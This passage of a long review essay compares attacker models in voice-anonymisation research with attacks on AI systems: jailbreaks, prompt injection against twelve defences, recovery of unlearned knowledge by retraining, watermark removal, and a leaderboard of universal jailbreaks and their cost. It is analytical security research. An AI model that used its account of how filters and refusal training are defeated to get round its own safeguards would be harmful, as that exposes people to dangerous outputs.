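| Voice, with one embedding per utterance, averaged | Lazy-informed | 43.77% | 40.26% | 37.59% |
| Words only | Lazy-informed | 39.55% | 32.51% | 28.20% |
| Voice and words | Lazy-informed | 37.18% | 28.02% | 22.63% |
| Voice, with one embedding for all the utterances together | Lazy-informed | 37.07% | 28.49% | 22.84% |
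| Voice, with one embedding for all the utterances together | Semi-informed | 15.10% | 8.83% | 6.96% |

The words alone identified people better than the simplest voice attack did. Better voice conversion can't solve this, since an anonymiser is supposed to keep the words. By the dominance check, the words-only EERs are slightly too high. The EER with 15 utterances fell from 28.20% to 26.51% when the attacker left the enrolment recordings unprocessed, presumably because the software transcribes ordinary speech more accurately.

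Garg and colleagues conclude that combining voice and words works better than either alone, but they base this on a comparison with the simplest voice attack. The better voice attack, which pools short slices of sound from all the utterances before making an embedding, does about as well as the combination without using words. That comparison is not entirely fair to the combination, because they trained its parts separately and the better voice attack as a whole. They did not test whether adding words helps a semi-informed attacker.

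One possible countermeasure is to change the words. Earlier work mostly masked or replaced names, places and other sensitive phrases. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) proposes using a language model to paraphrase the transcript, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure that can identify a speaker. This would suit someone who only needs to pass on the gist of a conversation, but would be useless for a court record or a study of how patients describe their symptoms.

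The timing of speech can also identify a speaker. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) attacked B3, a baseline that changes the voice, pitch and loudness but keeps the length of every speech sound. Their attack used only these lengths. The EER was 30.0% with one anonymised utterance on each side of the comparison, 10.4% with four and 3.9% with eight.

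The researchers trained the timing model on ordinary speech and argue that the same model could attack many different anonymisers. But their test made the attack easier by supplying exact transcripts and by locating the speech sounds with a model trained on B3's output, so the attacker still had access to the anonymiser. A real attacker would have to rely on automatic transcripts, and nobody yet knows how much this would weaken the attack.

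The attack's strength also depends on how much speech the attacker has. In the experiment, a conventional semi-informed attack on the same recordings had an EER of 22.9% with one utterance and 2.0% with eight. The VoicePrivacy contests score each trial utterance separately. This is reasonable for isolated voice commands, but an attacker with a recording of a phone call knows that dozens of utterances come from the same person. Someone who reads only that the attacker was "semi-informed" can't tell which of these situations the test covered.

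Accent is harder to assess. Bakari and colleagues (2026) used software that sorts English speech into 13 accents. It was right for 57% of original recordings, 28% after B4 and 8% after B5, the same as random guessing. After B4, it still recognised 62% of recordings with an English accent, but only 2% of those with a Malaysian accent.

Bakari and colleagues worry that such differences make anonymisation unfair, and for B4 the concern seems justified. Their criticism of B5, that the software still labelled 56% of Canadian recordings correctly, is less convincing. If an anonymiser makes nearly everyone sound North American, the software will be right about the Canadians because it often labels speakers "Canadian", and an attacker learns very little from that label.

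An attacker may also know things that aren't in the recording. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, studied the case where each anonymised recording comes with the speaker's approximate location. No suitable public data existed, so they took 22,024 speakers from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, and gave them invented addresses that matched census figures for Rutland, a small English county.

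They measured singling out, a test that Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization*, derived from European guidance on when data count as anonymous. The attacker makes a rule, such as "similarity to this voice above 0.8", and succeeds if exactly one person in the dataset fits it. The match doesn't have to be the right person, because the legal concern is whether the attacker can pick out an individual's record at all.

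An attacker can often do this by luck. If a rule fits each of n people with probability 1/n, the chance that it fits exactly one is

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. With 12,800 speakers and one utterance from each, the semi-informed attacker singled someone out 38.0% of the time using the voice alone, barely better than luck. When the attacker also knew each speaker's census area and that the target lived alone, the figure was 71.8%. There were then only 24 candidates on average, but luck would still have given just 37.8%. The voice contained enough information to distinguish between a few dozen people, though not between thousands.

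With the same extra facts, the ignorant attacker's rate rose from 34.3% to 39.5%. That is slightly higher than the semi-informed attacker's rate without them, so the ranking of the tiers holds only if all attackers have the same side information. Thiombiano and colleagues assigned artificial addresses without regard to the voices. In real data, a regional accent might help to confirm a location. But side information added little for the semi-informed attacker when there was plenty of speech, since with 30 utterances per person that attacker could already single someone out about 95% of the time in a set of 3,200.

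### What an average hides

The EER is an average over many pairs of recordings, but people who use an anonymiser usually care about their own risk. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies the speaker in half of all recordings. This could mean that every speaker has an even chance of being identified each time, or that the anonymiser always fails for half the speakers and always works for the other half.

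Vauquier and colleagues also measured linkability, the probability that the true speaker gets the highest similarity score of all the candidates. They tested a 2024 VoicePrivacy baseline against an attacker who retrains on its output. They call this attacker "informed", but it is the contests' semi-informed attacker. With one utterance and 20 candidates, linkability was 82% on original speech and 77% after anonymisation. With 10,000 candidates, the figures were 35% and 21%.

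The EER stayed at roughly 10% to 20% throughout because it compares recordings in pairs, which doesn't depend on how many other candidates there are, though Vauquier and colleagues see this stability as a failing. But the linkability test is closer to the situation of an employer trying to work out which of 20 staff members made an anonymous complaint, and an anonymiser that lowers the success rate from 82% to 77% gives the complainant almost no protection.

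Ranking the candidates can also expose a faulty test. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) compared two entries from the attacker contest, T8-5 and T10-2. Both had EERs of about 41% against the standard semi-informed attack. When the attacker ranked 40 candidates, the true speaker came first 4.6% of the time for T8-5 and 69.4% of the time for T10-2, compared with 2.5% by chance.

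Chandra and colleagues suspect that the enrolment recordings for T10-2 were not properly anonymised and still had their original voices. If so, the standard attack, though labelled "semi-informed", would have compared original voices with anonymised ones, much as an ignorant attacker does. Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling all the recordings before choosing which to compare.

Similarity rank disclosure measures the leak in bits. If the true speaker ranks first among N candidates with probability p, a first-place rank reveals log₂(Np) bits. For T10-2 this is log₂(40 × 0.694), or about 4.8 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify one person in 40 with certainty. For T8-5 it is 0.9 bits. The measure has both an average and a worst case, which can differ a lot. B4 revealed 0.26 bits on average and 2.30 bits at worst. The worst case is the most revealing rank, and it doesn't show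 whether the same people are exposed repeatedly.

*A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) reports linkability scores for each of 4,949 people in 18 set-ups, which combined two anonymisers, three semi-informed attackers and three lengths of conversation. Each score was an average over 55 tests with different groups of candidates. Many people scored near zero and many others near one, with relatively few in between.

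The speakers who were easiest to link mostly differed between set-ups. Dufour and colleagues labelled roughly the top quarter of speakers in each of 18 set-ups as easy to link. Only five speakers were in this group every time, but 86.9% were in it at least once. The researchers conclude that vulnerability depends on the combination of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech, and is not simply a trait of the speaker.

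The speaker still matters to some extent. If the 18 groups had been independent random quarters, over 99% of people would have been in at least one. Two random quarters would share about 14% of their combined membership, but the real groups shared about 39% when only the attacker's network changed and 29% when only the anonymiser changed. So a person who was easy to identify in one test is more likely than average to be easy to identify in another, but a good result in one test does not guarantee safety in the next.

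### A defence that spoils the attacker's recordings

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, propose protecting the ordinary recordings of a person that the attacker compares with anonymised speech. These recordings might come from social media, so they suggest adding faint noise to recordings before posting them. They design the noise so that a recording sounds nearly normal but turns into gibberish when the attacker runs it through the anonymiser.

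The noise works because both anonymisers studied, B4 and B5, convert speech into a sequence of codes from a fixed list. The defender knows which anonymiser they are using, so they can calculate small changes to the recording that push each moment of speech towards the wrong code. The method stops when at least 95% of the codes have changed, or after 700 steps.

Against the 2026 contest's standard attacker, this raised the EER from 14.33% to 45.14% for B4 and from 21.28% to 46.64% for B5. A version that limited the noise did about as well. The noise did little harm to B5's recordings. For B4, the contest's speech recogniser got 29.6% of the words in the protected recordings wrong without the limit and 7.0% with it, compared with 1.85% originally. A different recogniser made far fewer mistakes, so some of the errors may be specific to the contest's recogniser.

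These results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the noise. Panariello and colleagues also used B4 to test attackers who know about it and try to remove it. Two simple methods, adding a little random noise and running the recording through a general-purpose clean-up model, reduced the EER to between 20% and 22% at every noise level. A third, DAP, uses a clean-up model trained on speech with this kind of tampering. It removed almost all of the protection whenever the noise was within the limit and brought the EER back to around 14%.

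Panariello and colleagues report that the improvement persists against an attacker who knows about the noise. It does persist against the other clean-up methods, but the attacker only needs one that works. When the noise is within the limit, the defence adds very little against an informed attacker. Without the limit, the EER is still at most 22%, and the recordings are worse.

An attacker could also avoid the noise's effect without removing it. The noise takes effect when the recording goes through the anonymiser, and an ignorant attacker never takes that step. In the 2026 accent study, an ignorant attacker using the network for rhythm, intonation and accent had an EER of 34.2% against B4. That is well below 45%, so the defence would fail the dominance check if the network still worked on recordings with the noise added. Panariello and colleagues did not test whether it does. The protected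 recordings must also remain intelligible for people to post them, so an attacker could still transcribe them and study the speaker's choice of words.

Panariello and colleagues reply that the noise at least makes an attack more demanding, because the attacker has to train and run a clean-up model. That is a fair point about casual attackers, but it matters less for someone already prepared to anonymise hundreds of hours of speech and train a network on the result. Once someone has published a clean-up model, others can also reuse it. The defence also depends on adding the noise to every recording the attacker might find, since a single old voicemail without it would be enough for the ordinary attack.

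## Carrying the tiers over to AI models

The four attackers in speech research differ in several ways at once. A semi-informed attacker knows more about the anonymiser than an ignorant one, has a copy of it, and spends more computing time. These advantages go together because users should anonymise their recordings before sharing them, so the software has to be public, and anyone who wants to study it can also run it. In *Anonymizing Speech*, being aware of an anonymiser means having the model and its weights.

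With AI models, the advantages often come separately. Someone can read a detailed account of how a company trained its chatbot without ever getting hold of the weights. To apply the tiers to AI models, it helps to separate five things that an attacker may have:

- Knowledge of the design, such as which method the developers used to make a model forget a topic.
- The secret, if there is one, such as a watermark key.
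- Access to the system, which ranges from reading its outputs to retraining its weights.
- Feedback, meaning any way to find out whether an attack on the real target has worked.
- A budget of money, time and computing power.

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024) describes its attackers in much this way. It specifies separately whether the attacker can use the provider's model, can query its watermark detector, knows the watermarking algorithm and has the key. It also assumes that the attacker's budget is too small to train a language model from scratch.

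Feedback is easy to overlook because speech attackers get none from their target. They can compare a published recording with as many voices as they like, but nothing tells them whether a match is right. A chatbot replies to every attempt. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates this kind of feedback to the attacker's budget. If each reply reveals I bits about what the attacker wants to find out, and the attacker will accept an error rate of ε, the number of queries N has a lower limit:

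N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. The attacker then needs at least 67 queries if each reply reveals 0.1 bits, and at least 665 if it reveals 0.01 bits. A company can therefore raise the minimum number of queries an attack needs by showing users less.

*Bits Leaked per Query* calls any attack "adaptive" if it changes its queries in response to the model's replies. This is different from tuning an attack to a particular defence. PAIR, a program that keeps rewriting a prompt until the model complies, uses the model's replies even when nobody has tuned the program to the defence.

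Attackers can also get feedback without knowing how a defense works. In a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, people tried to remove invisible watermarks from images. Contestants in the "beige-box" track knew the watermarking algorithm but not its parameters, and those in the "black-box" track knew neither. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), contestants in both tracks could check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day. This feedback may have given even black-box contestants an advantage over real attackers, who might not have a detector to check against if they knew nothing about the watermark.

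Testers disagree about how large a budget to assume. Nasr and colleagues allow their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can defeat in 24 hours isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. That standard seems right for a developer who claims a defence is secure, but one who claims only to stop casual misuse also needs to know how much an attack would cost. Diaa and colleagues put the cost of their attack on watermarks at no more than ten dollars, which is a problem for the defence under either standard.

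### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

NIST defines white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers by what they know. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the terms by what a person can do with a system. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the activity of some neurons or the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights and the ability to retrain them. The paper puts documentation, source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which mostly gives a person knowledge of the design.

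Other authors define the tiers differently, especially grey-box. In Chu (2026), *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a grey-box attacker knows a system's architecture but not its weights. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs and hidden instructions, and is typically a business that uses another company's model. "Grey-box" could therefore describe an auditor who watches a model's neurons, a stranger who has read a technical paper about its architecture, or a business that has its chat logs, though each can do things that the other two can't.

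The speech tiers have the same problem. *Anonymizing Speech* classes the semi-informed attacker as grey-box because this attacker doesn't know the target voice. But the attacker has the anonymiser's weights and can run it at will, which Casper and colleagues would call white-box access.

Two attackers can also have the same access but different knowledge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) is about watermarks that prove who owns an image classifier. The owner trains the classifier to give prearranged answers to a secret set of images. The paper describes two thieves who have stolen the same classifier and know it contains a watermark. Only one knows which algorithm produced the secret images, so that thief can make similar images to practise on.

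Some attackers have plenty of access and need very little knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of a model's unlearned knowledge by retraining the model on ten examples unrelated to that knowledge. An attacker with the weights could do this without knowing which unlearning method the developers used. Diaa and colleagues studied the opposite case, an attacker who knows the watermarking algorithm in full but prepares the attack without seeing any of the provider's watermarked text or querying its detector.

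Access also doesn't always increase in neat steps. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model (one that runs on the company's own computers) without giving them the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which retraining on ten examples was enough to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These customers can retrain the model, which usually requires white-box access, even though they can't look inside it.

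### The tiers applied to three mitigations

The table below matches the speech tiers with attacks on refusal training, unlearning and watermarking. No published work seems to make this comparison, so the table is only one possible interpretation.

| Attacker | Refusal training | Unlearning | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant: a fixed test set | Stored jailbreaks that worked on earlier models | A standard set of questions on the unlearned topic | A fixed set of edits, such as swapping words for synonyms |
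| Lazy-informed: a generic attack, run unchanged | A published jailbreaking program with its default settings | The same kind of program, aimed at the unlearned topic | An ordinary paraphrasing program |
| Semi-informed: an attack tuned on the attacker's own copy of the defence | A jailbreak developed on a copy of the defended model | An attack designed for the unlearning method, possibly with retraining | A paraphraser trained against the same algorithm with the attacker's own keys |
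| Informed: the same, with the secret | The same, with the details of any filters and hidden instructions | No different from semi-informed if the weights are public | The same, with the provider's key |

The closest match is between the semi-informed speech attacker and the watermark attack of Diaa and colleagues. Their attacker prepares as follows:

1. The attacker takes a freely available language model, invents a watermark key and generates watermarked text with it.
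2. A paraphrasing model rewrites each text several times.
3. The attacker knows the invented key, so they can check which rewrites have lost the watermark. They also check which have kept their quality.
4. The attacker trains the paraphraser to prefer the successful rewrites to the failed ones.
5. The attacker repeats this with many different keys, and then uses the paraphraser on text with the provider's watermark.

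A semi-informed speech attacker likewise anonymises public recordings using target voices they choose themselves, then trains on the results, hoping that what they learn will carry over to the real anonymised recordings.

The two attacks can even go wrong in the same way. The early semi-informed attackers gave each training speaker a single target voice, and did worse than those who chose a new voice for every recording. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023), an attacker who practised with only one invented key was less effective against two of the watermarks tested, which the paper attributes to how much those two vary from key to key. In both fields, an attacker who practises on too few secrets may learn the peculiarities of those secrets rather than the weaknesses of the defence.

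The lazy-informed row fits less closely. A jailbreaking program with default settings attacks the defended model with tools that nobody has adapted to the defence, much as the speech attacker runs the anonymiser but keeps ordinary verification software. An ordinary paraphraser, however, makes no use of the watermark. A closer equivalent would be an attacker who generates some watermarked text and uses it to choose the best of several ready-made paraphrasers.

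A fixed test set is also a rough stand-in for an ignorant attacker, since people who know nothing about a defence can still be inventive. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an attacker who pieces together a forbidden answer from replies to several harmless-looking questions. It compares this with privacy research, where removing names from a dataset often fails to hide people's identities because someone can combine the remaining details with what they already know. The attacker needs patience and some background knowledge but doesn't have to know how the developers trained the model to refuse, and a stored list of jailbreaks would probably miss the attack.

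### What the secret is

In the VoicePrivacy contests, the secret is the set of random numbers, if any, that the anonymiser draws for each recording (*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*). A watermark key is usually more valuable to an attacker, because a provider may use one key for many texts.

The key also lets the attacker check whether a paraphrase has removed the watermark. Suppose each paraphrase has a 50% chance of removing it, independently of the others. An attacker without the key has to pick one untested and succeeds half the time. An attacker with the key can make five, test them all and use one without the watermark, which works about 97% of the time. Anyone who can query the provider's detector can do the same without stealing the key. A public detector can therefore give a semi-informed attacker much of the advantage of an informed one.

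Neither unlearning nor refusal training depends on a secret when a model's weights are public. In unlearning, the developers may withhold the original model and the text they used, but an attacker can often do without them. Łucki and colleagues assume access to the original model but note that retraining the unlearned model can produce an equivalent. The semi-informed and informed tiers then merge, and the developers have no key to change after a successful attack. Unlearning therefore has to actually remove the knowledge.

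Hosted models have secrets, including the weights, the system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) and any filters on inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box user can't study these filters separately from the rest of the system. A user who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter, which makes it harder to decide what to try next.

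These details make poor keys by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, who want a secret to be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. A company can change a filter's threshold in minutes, but replacing the filter may mean training a new one. Users can also learn a lot by querying the model. One attack in *Bits Leaked per Query* is designed to make a model reveal its system prompt, starting from only 20 handwritten requests.

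The informed tier can be useful even when no real attacker is likely to reach it. *Anonymizing Speech* recommends the test to designers because it helps show whether a better score comes from a better anonymiser or just from a badly prepared attacker. A company can run the same kind of test on its own filters, since it knows everything about them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A speech attacker can practise in private for as long as they like. Someone attacking a hosted model has no copy of it, so they have to practise on the real system or on a substitute. Some attacks need a lot of practice. GCG, a well-known program that searches for a string of text that will jailbreak a model, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, according to Nasr and colleagues. That is 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody would notice this on a downloaded model,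 but a company that received that many similar requests from one account could close the account. GCG also needs gradients, which a hosted model doesn't normally provide.

An attacker can instead develop a jailbreak on an open model and try it on the hosted one, but it may not work there. The semi-informed row of the table therefore probably overestimates most attackers of hosted models, though not all, since weights can leak and a determined attacker can open new accounts. Chu's threat model also includes persistence, which distinguishes a single attempt from a long campaign. The speech tiers have no equivalent.

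Testers don't have to accept the same restrictions. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. An auditor with this access could act as the semi-informed attacker against a hosted model.

Attackers also have more time against some protections than others. Nobody can improve the protection of an anonymised recording once other people have copies, so an attacker can wait years for better software. The same is true of downloaded weights and watermarked text. The owner of a hosted model can change its defences as soon as somebody reports a jailbreak, although people keep any harmful answers the model has already given them.

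Retraining an unlearned model causes a different problem because it changes the model being tested, whereas a semi-informed speech attacker retrains their own software and leaves the anonymised recordings unchanged. If an attacker trains the unlearned model on a virology textbook and it then passes a virology exam, it may have recovered its old knowledge or learned the subject again from the textbook.

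Łucki and colleagues deal with this by limiting what counts as a failure of unlearning. Under their definition, it fails if any one method recovers a significant amount of the knowledge, either without changing the weights or by retraining on material with little or no connection to it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also try to separate hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge. They retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on others that can't be worked out from the first set. Both approaches show whether unlearning removed the knowledge. An attacker who wants a model that knows virology won't care whether the knowledge was hidden or newly taught, so a safety test should also report how much retraining it takes to give the model that knowledge, whatever the training material.

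The scores also differ, because the equal error rate (EER) is an average, while a single success against a chatbot can cause serious harm if it produces, say, working instructions for a weapon. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and over 99% in 500. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse one request every time and always comply with another. Even so, a defence that stops 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who keeps trying.

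Averages are more informative about some other harms. For example, a spammer who wants to get thousands of messages past a watermark detector cares about the overall success rate. In speech anonymisation, though, one success can also matter to the person it identifies. In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and Aloradi (2025) attacked anonymised recordings using only the words. The mean equal error rate (EER) of 35% suggests fairly good protection, but the EER was as low as 2% for certain speakers. These speakers were reading books aloud, so the attack may have worked partly by identifying the book rather than the reader.

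Success is also harder to define for attacks on a language model than for attacks on an anonymiser. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that language models produce free-form text, and that developers often define safety in very general terms, such as not helping anyone to harm others. Testers usually let another program decide whether an attack has succeeded. *Bits Leaked per Query*, for example, counts a jailbreak as successful if a safety classifier flags the reply as harmful. An attack tuned against such a program may fool it without defeating the defence, by producing replies that look dangerous but contain nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

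## Refusal training and jailbreak defences

A language model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question about making poison as readily as one about making bread. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights to make the refusals in its training examples more likely. In a common second stage, the model writes several replies to each request, people or another model rate them, and the developers adjust the weights to favour replies like those rated highly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) also recommends deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about conflicting instructions before it acts.

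Refusal training has to include harmless requests that look harmful, such as a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless. For this reason, the safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests models on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Developers can't write an example of every possible request, so the model has to generalise from the ones it has seen, and jailbreaks exploit the gaps in what it learned.

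A filter is a separate program that checks the user's input or the model's output and blocks anything it classes as harmful. Some companies also monitor the model's reasoning or the activity inside its network. With refusal training alone, an attacker only has to get the model to comply. If there are filters too, the request must also get past the input filter and the reply must get past the output filter. A company can replace a filter without retraining the model. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

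### The twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, three train the model, three add text to the prompt, four are filters, and two run a hidden check on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about it. Only Circuit Breakers, which trains the model, and RPO, which adds text to the prompt, aim to stop jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection, so most of the paper's evidence concerns a slightly different problem from refusing harmful requests.

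Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search to find attacks:

- Gradient-based search uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. They used it only on RPO, and consider such methods still unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, and received the defended model's reply and a score after every attempt.
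- Evolutionary search keeps a collection of attacks and has a language model rewrite the promising ones, with up to 800 queries for each target.
- More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

These attackers also differed in knowledge and access. The model trained by reinforcement learning received the part of each paper that explains how the defence works. Its score depended partly on the probability that the defended model assigned to the attacker's desired reply, and an ordinary chatbot user can't see that probability. When the evolutionary search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score. The human contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see its reasoning and actions after each attempt.

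The table gives the highest success rate that any automated attack achieved against each defence. The fixed attack comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf. A dash means Nasr and colleagues tested the defence on a different benchmark. The AgentDojo results are for Gemini-2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
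|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| RPO | Prompt | – | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
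| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | – | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

Most of the defences' original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's paper reported 2%, and Data Sentinel's reported that the defence missed almost no attacks. The table's figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. An undefended model is about as accurate, and the attack got past Data Sentinel every time.

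All three trained defences failed. Each trains the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will learn to resist others. MetaSecAlign allows the cleanest comparison because it is a retrained version of a public model, Llama-3.3 70B. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the evolutionary search's only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, so the training made attacks harder, but not by enough to matter to an attacker who can send a few dozen queries.

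Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers had the same problem. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks on the current version of the classifier throughout its training did help. This would presumably be much slower for a language model, since finding a single attack can take dozens of queries.

A fixed attack can also make a useless defence look perfect. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to stop it completely. The evolutionary search succeeded on the same undefended model 75% of the time. Similarly, the 1% success rate against Spotlighting came from using it with MetaSecAlign, where the rate was only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference. Testers should therefore try each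 attack on the undefended model first.

Some defences seemed to help GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting reduced the evolutionary search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome these defences, but they don't report trying one. They say that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so part of the reduction may be luck.

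The tests of MELON come closest to measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing about a defence. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if any action appears in both runs. With MELON protecting Llama-3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. An evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with exact details of how it worked. Letting the attacker search and learn from the results therefore added 53 percentage points, and telling it about the defence added another 19.

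Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences, since the benchmarks differed and they chose the attacks to suit each defence, so the table is not a ranking. PIGuard has the best figure, 71%, but Gemini-2.5 Pro completed only 39% of users' legitimate tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. Adjusting the filter to let more legitimate work through might also let more attacks through.

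Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising type of defence, the "plan-then-execute" system, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. In such a system, the model decides what to do before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions planted in that text can't change the plan. These systems only suit tasks that a model can plan in advance, but where they work, the protection doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

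### People compared with automated attacks

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the human contest and the evolutionary search. The contestants collectively succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

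The share of contestants' entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. For five of the six models tested, that share was higher with PromptGuard than with no filter, although the filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. This may be because the scoring rewarded short attacks, which gave contestants who had found a working attack a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

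### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* come from research papers. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, has tested commercial models with whatever protection their developers provide. Timm and colleagues, who ran the tests in June and July 2026, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

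They call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each area had 72 requests. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per area, and continued only if it worked on at least four.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
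|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise because the expert's set was half the size. The expert's success rate was 12 times the random attacker's for Grok 4.5 and 26 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert relied on experience of what tends to work and did not tailor the set to any particular model. Both attackers had the same access and neither adapted to the target, so describing both only as "black-box" would hide the expert's much greater skill.

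Newer models aren't always better protected. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the number on Grok 4.5 was similar or higher in each of the other four areas.

The counts may be too low. Timm and colleagues used an automated system to judge the replies and compared its verdicts with human ones on 600 examples. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The system missed a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology, which might help explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in that area. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros for the two strongest models, because people who checked 200 replies from earlier models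 by the same two companies found no successful jailbreaks.

The human reviewers looked for specific, usable instructions, but Timm and colleagues did not test whether the instructions were correct. A universal jailbreak in their sense gets the model to cooperate, but may not give an attacker real help.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI also reports the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search as $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, FAR.AI divided the total spent on testing by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Total spending works out to about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

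FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every area. The technical report contradicts this, since it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in any one area and reports none for biology.

An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend money differently. Timm and colleagues imagine someone who picks combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and tests the promising ones on about 100. Using their default settings, the formula for the expected cost is roughly

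cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/w) × r

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the chance that a combination passes the first check, and w is the chance that it passes both. The last term, r, is at least 1 and is higher when the successful combinations are minor variations on a single idea. Suppose a query costs 10 cents, 20% of combinations pass the first check, 5% pass both, and r is 1.5. The attacker needs an average of 27 queries per combination and tries 20 combinations, which costs $54, or $81 after multiplying by r.

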